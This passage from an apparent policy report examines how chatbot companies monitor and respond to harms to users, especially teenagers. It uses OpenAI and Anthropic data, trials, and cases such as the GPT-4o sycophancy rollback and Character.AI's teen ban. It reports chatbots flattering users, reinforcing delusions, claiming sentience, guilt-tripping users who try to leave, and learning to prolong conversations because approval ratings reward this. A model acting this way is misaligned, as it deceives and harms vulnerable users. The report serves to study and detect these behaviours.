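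These estimates are also vulnerable to the base-rate problem. If the classifier wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. The study says its rates are not precise. The true rate of actualised harm may be higher than reported, because the study could count such harm only when users mentioned it in the same conversation.

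In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval fell below average only when users' value judgments or actions appeared to have actually been distorted, which they often regretted. Users seem to object when they notice the harm, and people who have come to believe something false usually don't notice. A company that trains on such ratings risks rewarding the distortion, as Williams and colleagues demonstrated with simulated users.

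Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations. Changes in the model could explain this, but so could changes in who gives ratings or in how much users confide.

Claude's terms exclude minors, and the study did not separate out any who got past the age limit, so it provides almost no evidence about them.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

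OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts users instead of conversations. It estimates the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show each of three signs. The last column applies these estimates to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
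| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row. OpenAI does not seem to have updated these estimates since October 2025, though ChatGPT's models have changed many times.

OpenAI's estimates indicate how many users may need careful treatment, but they do not measure whether ChatGPT treats those users well or has made them worse. The estimates depend heavily on the detector. OpenAI compares detection to testing for a rare disease and warns that the estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

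To judge how the models treated users, psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, while random guesses would agree half the time.

OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. The average is reassuring about typical teenagers but not about the heaviest users. If 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours a day and the rest for ten minutes, the average would still be about 13 minutes.

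凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story, reports that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or left within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that its measures work, but many conversations end within any given five minutes even without a reminder. OpenAI could measure the reminders' effect by delaying them for a random sample of conversations and comparing how many teenagers pause or leave in each group.

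### Telling misalignment from innocent explanations

Monitoring finds behaviour that could have several causes. The four kinds of behavioural misalignment need different comparisons to tell a harmful tendency from an innocent explanation.

#### Flattery

In conversation logs, flattery appears as frequent praise, agreement with weak arguments, and a change of opinion as soon as the user objects. Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found signs of flattery in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. But their definition of flattery includes summarising what the user has said in an affirming way, which good listeners also do, and a user's idea may deserve the praise.

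A company can test whether a model flatters its users by sending the same request twice and changing only who is said to have written the work. If the model calls a business plan brilliant when it is presented as the user's and mediocre when it is presented as a rival's, the plan's quality cannot explain the difference. The company doesn't need to judge how good the plan is to make this comparison.

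#### Dependence

A user who is becoming dependent may return more often, complain about message limits, dismiss other help, or ask the chatbot to make trivial decisions. One group summary in Anthropic's study includes the question "should I shower or eat first". Heavy use alone is weak evidence of dependence, because a student may use a chatbot all week before an exam. Even when a user is dependent, the chatbot may not have encouraged it. About a quarter of the heavily reliant users in the study had no working support from other people, and some of them may have turned to Claude for that reason.

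The model's effect on users is easier to isolate. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who were going to talk for longer anyway may be more likely to become romantic. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message could have received a warmer or cooler reply by chance. A company that records the probability of each kind of reply could compare what users did after each kind. If users stayed longer after warmer replies, and reported in later surveys that they saw less of their friends, the model's warmth would be a likely cause.

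#### Reinforcement of delusions

The clearest signal is a chatbot that confirms an implausible belief and then helps to build on it. In Anthropic's study, this usually happened when a user sought confirmation, Claude gave it in emphatic terms such as "CONFIRMED", and the user returned with a larger claim. Claude rarely made things up outright. In the logs Moore and colleagues collected, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages.

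These percentages do not describe ordinary use, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who had been harmed and excluded logs without signs of delusion. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model, and the four participants who gave their details were adults aged 30 to 55. The logs can still show how conversations involving delusion develop. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that tests need long, realistic conversations like these because general collections of chats do not cover the same kinds of interaction.

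A monitor can mistake fiction, religious belief or a true account of being stalked for a delusion. Clinicians who read the whole conversation can catch some of these mistakes. To isolate the model's role in a delusion, a company can send it the user's latest claim with and without the earlier conversation. If the model questions the claim in a fresh conversation but endorses it after 100 messages, the history has weakened its judgment. If it endorses the claim both times, it may lack the knowledge to see what is wrong.

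#### Manipulation

Manipulation is the hardest of the four to recognise, because it depends on whose interests the pressure serves. Possible signs are that the chatbot makes the user feel guilty for trying to leave, claims to have feelings, or uses a weakness the user has confided to persuade them. But pressure can also serve the user's interests, as when a good friend urges someone with chest pains to go to hospital, and some adults ask a companion chatbot to act jealous.

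A company can compare how its chatbot responds when pushing back would benefit the user and when it would mainly benefit the company. For example, a user may want to stop taking a prescribed medicine, or to stop talking and go to sleep. Pushback only about the medicine suggests concern for the user, while equally strong pushback about sleep suggests that the model has learned to prolong conversations. Comparing versions trained with and without rewards for longer use would show whether those rewards caused the habit, but only the company can run that test.

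### What conversations leave out

Some conversations contain things that nobody else knows. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. But a chat log cannot show whether a user slept, went to school or made up with a friend after closing the app.

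Monitoring also splits a user's history into separate chats. Anthropic's study rated each conversation on its own, so it would probably have missed the student in the first section, whose chatbot approved a little more of her withdrawal each evening. Following one account over months would help, but it would still miss chats the user has on another chatbot or a parent's account.

A product can look safer when distressed users stop using it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are distressed at the start. Half of them feel worse and leave within a month, while only a tenth of the other users leave. Distressed users then make up 50 of the remaining 860, or 5.8% instead of 10%. The company would see the rate of distress fall by almost half, although nobody had improved. It can avoid this mistake by choosing a group of users at the start, with their consent, and surveying all of them later, including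 those who have left.

### Studies that measure outcomes

The best evidence about how chatbots affect people's lives comes from randomized trials. Moore and colleagues cite one in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot. Their symptoms fell significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list. The chatbot was built for treatment, so the result may not apply to general-purpose chatbots.

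Trials of more ordinary conversation have been less encouraging. *Who's in Charge?* cites two from 2025 that found no discernible long-term benefit to users' well-being. In one, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues studied 2,302 British adults, some of whom discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three-quarters of those later said they had followed its advice. After two to three weeks, they were no better off than people who had only chatted casually with it.

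In the other study, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues gave about 3,500 adults chatbots adjusted to seek a relationship with the user to varying degrees. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but they grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A company that looked only at its logs would see people coming back and could easily conclude that they were satisfied.

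Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed nearly 1,000 adults using ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice, and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding does not show that heavy use caused the loneliness.

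*Who's in Charge?* reports that Cheng and colleagues found that people who had discussed a conflict with a flattering chatbot were less willing to repair the relationship. The participants were adults, but a parent might have a similar worry about a teenager who has quarrelled with a friend.

There is much less evidence on adolescents. In one of the larger longitudinal studies, published in 2024, Huang, Lai and colleagues surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. The share they classed as dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24%. Adolescents with more anxiety and depression in the first survey were more likely to be dependent in the second, but dependence in the first survey did not predict later mental health problems. This suggests that distress often comes before dependence. The study does not rule out harm from chatbots, because it relied on questionnaires, covered AI in general, and could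 not show whether a model comforted distressed teenagers or isolated them.

If distressed teenagers are more likely to become dependent on a chatbot, distress and dependence will appear together in the company's logs even if the chatbot is harmless. The company therefore needs a randomised holdback to find out whether the chatbot adds to the distress. None of the trials above enrolled minors.

### What chatbot companies could learn from drug surveillance

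Medicine also has to look for rare harms after a product is on sale. It combines voluntary reports with active searches of health records.

Doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect to schemes such as Britain's Yellow Card or the FDA's reporting system. These schemes can reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for. Fifteen reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants led American health authorities to suspend the first rotavirus vaccine in 1999, within a year of its launch. Later studies confirmed the link and put the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000.

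Voluntary reports cannot give a rate by themselves, because most cases go unreported and nobody counts the people who had no problem. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the typical study, about 94% of side effects had gone unreported. Analysts therefore look for products with an unusual mix of complaints:

reporting ratio = share of this product's reports that mention the harm ÷ share of other products' reports that mention it

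If 40 of 200 reports about one chatbot mentioned delusions, compared with 50 of 1,000 about all the others, the rate would be four times as high (20% versus 5%). That would justify an investigation but not prove that the chatbot was more dangerous, because a single news story can prompt hundreds of people to report the same thing.

Active surveillance starts from everyone who received a drug. The FDA's Sentinel system searches insurance and medical records for later diagnoses and compares people who took the drug with similar people who did not. The organisations that hold the records run the same search on their own computers and send back mainly totals.

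Only parts of either system exist for chatbots. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, supplied some of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. New York will have a website for complaints. On the active side, Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed. But doctors don't routinely record whether a patient uses a chatbot, so researchers cannot calculate how often users come to harm.

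A shared system would need at least:

- one place where users, parents, doctors and companies can report suspected harm;
- common definitions, with classifiers that researchers have checked by hand for each language and age group;
- the number of users behind each count, along with the model version and whether the account was in an under-18 mode;
- volunteers who agree to link their conversations to surveys or health records;
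- an organisation independent of the companies that can ask new questions and publish the answers.

Anthropic has published the prompts it used to rate conversations, and Moore and colleagues have released their annotation tool. Companies could already run the same classifiers on their own conversations and share only the counts, as Sentinel's partners do. Moore and colleagues want companies to go further and share anonymised records of harmful events, including borderline cases that might serve as early warnings, with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories.

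A company that looks harder for problems will find more of them. If regulators or newspapers treat a high count as proof of a bad product, companies will have a reason to use classifiers that miss problems. Independent checks of what the classifiers miss would weaken that incentive. Companies also have different users, which makes rankings unreliable, so monitoring would be better at detecting a change in one product after an update than at deciding which product is safest.

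### The privacy of monitored minors

Monitoring teenagers for research can intrude less on their privacy than monitoring them to protect individuals. A company needs only a sample of conversations to estimate how often a model flatters teenagers, and its staff need not know who wrote them. To alert a parent, the company has to identify the teenager and reveal something about what they wrote.

Research on these conversations still carries privacy risks. A summary of a large group reveals little about any one child, but a description that combines rare details, such as a particular illness and a small town, could identify someone. Teenagers also write about friends and relatives who never agreed to the research. A company can reduce these risks by publishing only summaries of large groups, deleting the sampled conversations after a fixed period, and barring their use for advertising or for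 making the product more engaging. Human reviewers should see a teenager's messages only when a classifier's accuracy needs checking or someone may be in danger.

False alerts are harder to justify, and even an accurate detector will send many of them because suicidal planning is rare. Suppose that a million teenagers have linked accounts and that 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which is OpenAI's estimate for all users. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others would send about 1,000 false alerts along with 1,350 correct ones. Some parents would respond to a false alert with a kind question, but others might search their child's phone or punish the child.

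A correct alert can also do harm if the parent is the source of the danger. If a girl writes that she wants to die because her father hits her, she needs an adult's help, but the alert should not go to her father. The risk grows as alerts cover more situations, and OpenAI now also notifies parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats. A safer design would let a teenager name another trusted adult in advance and have a trained person review an alert for signs of abuse before it goes out.

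Waiting for more evidence reduces false alerts but delays the correct ones. In Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens, only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations produced a notification, according to 凤凰网. A delay of weeks is too long for a teenager in immediate danger. In such cases the chatbot's reply matters more than the alert, because the teenager sees it at once and nobody else is notified.

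Teenagers have a strong claim to know about monitoring, even though secrecy would make it easier. When they join, the company should briefly explain what its systems look for, who may read a message, and what would lead it to contact a parent. Some teenagers will then hide their worst moments or move to an unlinked account, so the company will detect fewer crises and its data will make teenagers look better off than they are. It can estimate this effect by surveying teenagers anonymously about what they avoid telling the chatbot and where they go instead.

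## Deciding to widen, pause or withdraw access

At the end of a stage, a company can widen access to the next group, hold access where it is, pause the stage while somebody investigates, or withdraw the product from people who already use it. Monitoring after launch leads to the same choices.

### A decision rule

Stopping access should take less evidence than widening it. Suppose a company decides in advance that its chatbot may add at most two percentage points to the share of teenagers who become dependent on chatbots. It widens access only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase is below two points. It pauses if the best estimate goes above two points at any check. Otherwise, current users keep their access, nobody new joins, and the company collects more data. Each harm needs its own limit, and the limit for a severe harm should be far lower.

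| Decision | Condition | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Widen | Every harm is below its limit, and the stage has reached its planned size and length | The head of the product and an independent reviewer, jointly |
| Hold | The results are too uncertain to widen | Either of them |
| Pause | An estimate passes its limit, or an event on the stop list occurs | Any of several named people, without asking permission |
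| Withdraw | The product probably causes harm above the limit, and no tested fix is ready | The independent reviewer or the company's executives |

The power to pause access is effective only if the people who hold it can use it outside working hours and don't lose pay or promotion when growth slows. Restarting access should require the independent reviewer's agreement.

Ethics boards weigh a child's risk against the benefit to that child, and a company should do the same, leaving out its revenue and any benefit to adults. It can weigh mild harms against the child's benefits, but no amount of homework help should offset replies that encourage suicide.

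The company should publish the limits and the stop list before the stage begins. Afterwards, it should publish the result for every listed harm, the decision, any dissent, and any departure from the plan. It can withhold details that might identify a child and any test prompts that would lose their value if developers trained on them.

### One set of results, two decisions

Two reasonable rules for access can still lead to different decisions. In this invented example, 3,000 teenagers use a chatbot for three months while another 3,000, chosen at random, wait. A survey at the start identifies 300 in each group as anxious or isolated.

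| Number of teenagers at the end | Anxious or isolated (300 per group) | Others (2,700 per group) | All (3,000 per group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In serious distress, with the chatbot | 90 | 150 | 240 |
| In serious distress, waiting | 96 | 204 | 300 |
| Dependent on a chatbot, with the chatbot | 36 | 84 | 120 |
| Dependent on a chatbot, waiting | 18 | 72 | 90 |

Under the first rule, which pools all users, the company widens access. Dependence rose by one percentage point, and the 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.9 is just within the limit of two. Sixty fewer teenagers were in distress, and only 30 more were dependent.

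The second rule applies the same limit to each group named in advance. Among anxious or isolated teenagers, dependence rose by six points, with an interval of 1.4 to 10.6, so the company pauses. This group had 18 of the 30 extra cases of dependence, but its cases of distress fell by only six, out of a total fall of 60.

The second rule is closer to the principles of paediatric research, because it does not let a benefit to one child justify a risk to another. But it delays access for the other teenagers, whose distress fell by two percentage points. For every million of them who wait while the company looks for a fix, about 20,000 may be in distress who otherwise would not be. The company can't admit only these teenagers, because no check at sign-up reliably identifies who is isolated. Choosing between the rules after seeing this table would be a mistake, because a product team would find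 good arguments for the first and a cautious reviewer would find good arguments for the second.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, after its tests and a small trial with users had looked good. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) adds that some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It gave users' approval more weight than its testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

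Users soon complained in public. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's account describes how the model behaved but not what happened to its users. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If 0.07% of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI later estimated for a typical week, up to 350,000 such people could have encountered the update, and nobody seems to have followed them up.

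The trial before launch was in effect a first stage, and it failed because it measured users' approval. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but the decision would have changed only if somebody had measured flattery or listened to the testers. OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trials with users look good. In August 2026 it released GPT-5.6 Sol even though the model's performance on self-harm had declined in simulated conversations. The promise had set no threshold, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI broke it.

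### Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to millions of user-created characters. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), this affected about 10% of its 20 million users.

The company faced lawsuits from families, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy, and questions from regulators. It had already tried parental controls and stricter filters. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that it had seen teenagers use the bots for hours at a time or steer towards restricted topics, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. He added, "This wasn't a very hard decision." In its press release, the company also raised the question of how open-ended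 chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Content filters could not have resolved that concern, which is about behaviour and dependence. But the company did not announce any measured rate of harm that had crossed a limit, and its decision followed more than a year of deaths, lawsuits and publicity.

Some teenagers grieved when Character.AI banned users under 18. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes one who "cried over it for days" and another who had used the app for comfort when they couldn't talk to friends or a therapist. Researchers writing in The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) regret that the ban also ended playful and creative uses. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes weak age enforcement and anecdotal evidence that young people still got in.

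These reports do not establish whether most of the roughly two million users ended up better or worse off. Character.AI could have learned more by ending access for a randomly chosen half two weeks before the rest and surveying a sample from each half. Everyone was going to lose access anyway, so the comparison would have done little harm unless the chats were so dangerous that two more weeks mattered.

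### OpenAI's postponed adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults. He argued that adults should be free to decide for themselves and said that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). But the decision also concerned minors, because OpenAI's age classifier had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

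In January 2026, OpenAI briefed its council of well-being advisers on ChatGPT's planned "adult mode". They objected unanimously, warning that it could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would find a way in. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, relays a report that they were "furious". By then OpenAI had already told them it would go ahead. Staff had raised concerns about compulsive use, while Altman had suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to The Decoder.

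OpenAI delayed the launch from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to work on other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. By 26 March there was no launch date, and The Next Web (2026) reported objections from investors as well as staff and advisers. OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September the project still had no date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

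This was the only one of the three decisions that came before any user was exposed, so there are no outcomes to measure. Adults who wanted the feature either went without it or used another product, but it is unclear how many did each. The advisers may have been right about the risks, but they could not stop the launch themselves. OpenAI halted it about two months after they objected, when investors were uneasy and the company was also dropping other projects, so the advisers' objections may not have been decisive. OpenAI could make its promised research more useful by stating beforehand what results would lead it to launch the mode or abandon it.

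### Withdrawing access without adding harm

The April 2025 rollback removed a version of GPT-4o that was only a few days old, so users had hardly had time to grow attached to it. Retiring the model was much harder. According to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, 641 days after its release. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep it. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), one user credits GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. Campaigners are not typical users, but the contrast with the April rollback is a good reason to set early triggers for pausing, since withdrawal becomes more painful the longer people have used a product.

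The strength of the reaction also depends on what people lose. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts in which users of the companion app Replika expressed more sadness and loss after the app removed erotic roleplay than ChatGPT users did after GPT-5 replaced an earlier model. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet.

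Losing access may be dangerous for a few users. Before Character.AI's ban took effect, Jodi Halpern, a Berkeley bioethicist who supported it, warned that a child might feel as if a best friend had died. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that she asked California to alert parents. The state's health department publicised sources of support the day before the cutoff and noted that experts were still assessing the effects (California Department of Public Health's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025)).

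As precautions, Character.AI announced the change widely, limited daily chat time before the cutoff, listed other sources of help, and consulted teenagers through the charity ConnectSafely about how to tell users. Its spokesperson said this gave users time to adjust. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media thought the limits were better than stopping overnight, but wanted a slower reduction, guidance for parents and direct links to clinicians.

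Nobody has tested these methods against one another. The best evidence on what helps comes from Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, who analysed about 800 Reddit posts about losing a companion. People who thought the loss was reversible often got stuck in repeated attempts to restore the companion, while those who saw it as final were more likely to move on. People who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find more closure, although they may simply have been readier to leave. Together with the experience at Character.AI, this suggests a procedure:

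1. Remove any immediately dangerous behaviour at once, and stop new users from joining. Keep the rest of the product running for a while if it is safe enough.
2. Give a firm date and a plain reason. A company that may reverse its decision should say so, because false finality and false hope both do harm.
3. Reduce daily use over several weeks, more slowly for the heaviest users, and let people leave earlier if they choose.
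4. Prevent the chatbot from pleading, expressing hurt or staging an emotional farewell. Namvarpour and colleagues likewise recommend that a companion show no distress when a user leaves.
5. Let users download their conversations, but don't urge them to. Some people find comfort in an archive, and others use it to rebuild the companion elsewhere.
6. Offer contact with a trained person to users who seem to be struggling, and survey a sample of users one and three months later.

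The surveys matter because silence is weak evidence that people are coping. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) warns that users may hide their grief because they expect others to judge them. A company can also prepare before it needs to withdraw anything. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) proposes measuring attachment throughout deployment, by tracking sustained daily use or running voluntary surveys, and adjusting the pace of changes to match.

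### Who pays for a wrong decision

A company gains users and revenue by widening access, while users and their families bear most of the harm. Suppose that admitting a million teenagers would earn a company $20 million and bring the teenagers benefits worth $30 million, but would seriously harm 100 of them, at a cost of $1 million each. Overall, widening would do $50 million more harm than good. But if only five of the 100 families win compensation, the company pays $5 million and still gains $15 million.

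To make the company bear the full cost through compensation alone, courts would have to award

damages per successful claim = harm per case ÷ share of cases in which the company pays

In this example that is $20 million per claim. Companies also have reputations and investors to consider, which may be why Character.AI gave up a tenth of its users and OpenAI postponed a feature it expected to be profitable. But those pressures come from publicity, and dependence that builds up quietly gets little publicity.

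| Remedy | When it works | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Before or between stages | Whether the company followed its plan and measured harm properly | The company often chooses and pays the auditor |
| Regulator | Before launch if its approval is required, otherwise afterwards | Whatever the law lets it demand | It may lack expertise, or take longer than a model stays in use |
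| Liability | After someone is harmed | Internal records and the reasons for decisions | It comes late and may discourage companies from looking for harm |
| Required reporting | Continuously | Changes over time, and differences between companies | Companies count their own cases |

Of these, audit is best suited to a decision to widen access, because it can happen before the next group joins. The auditor needs access to internal results, and somebody must have the power to act on the findings. Outside testers have neither that access nor that power. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports on an assessment by Common Sense Media that did not oblige OpenAI to change anything. Required reporting would help auditors and regulators spot a company whose numbers look implausibly good. Liability is a useful backstop, provided that courts treat a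 failure to test as worse than a documented test with a bad result. Otherwise, a company's safest legal strategy would be not to test.

### What lawsuits can bring to light

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). They also accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product.

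OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It said that no system can be perfect, that it would keep working with experts on safeguards, and that states should adopt policies for the whole industry, not just one company.

The complaints are allegations. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share lawyers and that large passages are identical, so the complaints are not eight independent investigations. Better evidence may come if a case survives OpenAI's attempts to dismiss it and enters discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. Because the states allege deception, what OpenAI knew is central. They could ask for unpublished test results, error rates for age prediction,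 warnings from staff, and records of who approved each launch. Such records would show whether a model did badly with vulnerable users and whether anybody with the power to stop it knew.

Much of this evidence may never become public, because courts can keep company documents confidential and a settlement can end a case before trial. Lawyers also select the documents that help their side, so a shocking message from one employee is less informative than a full set of test results. States could ask companies to publish the full results as part of any settlement.

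Xinhua reports that some of the states also want limits on building AI models that improve themselves, except where the developer can show that a model is aligned with human values. A judge who granted that request would have to decide what evidence is enough. No company has published a threshold for this, even for letting teenagers use a chatbot.
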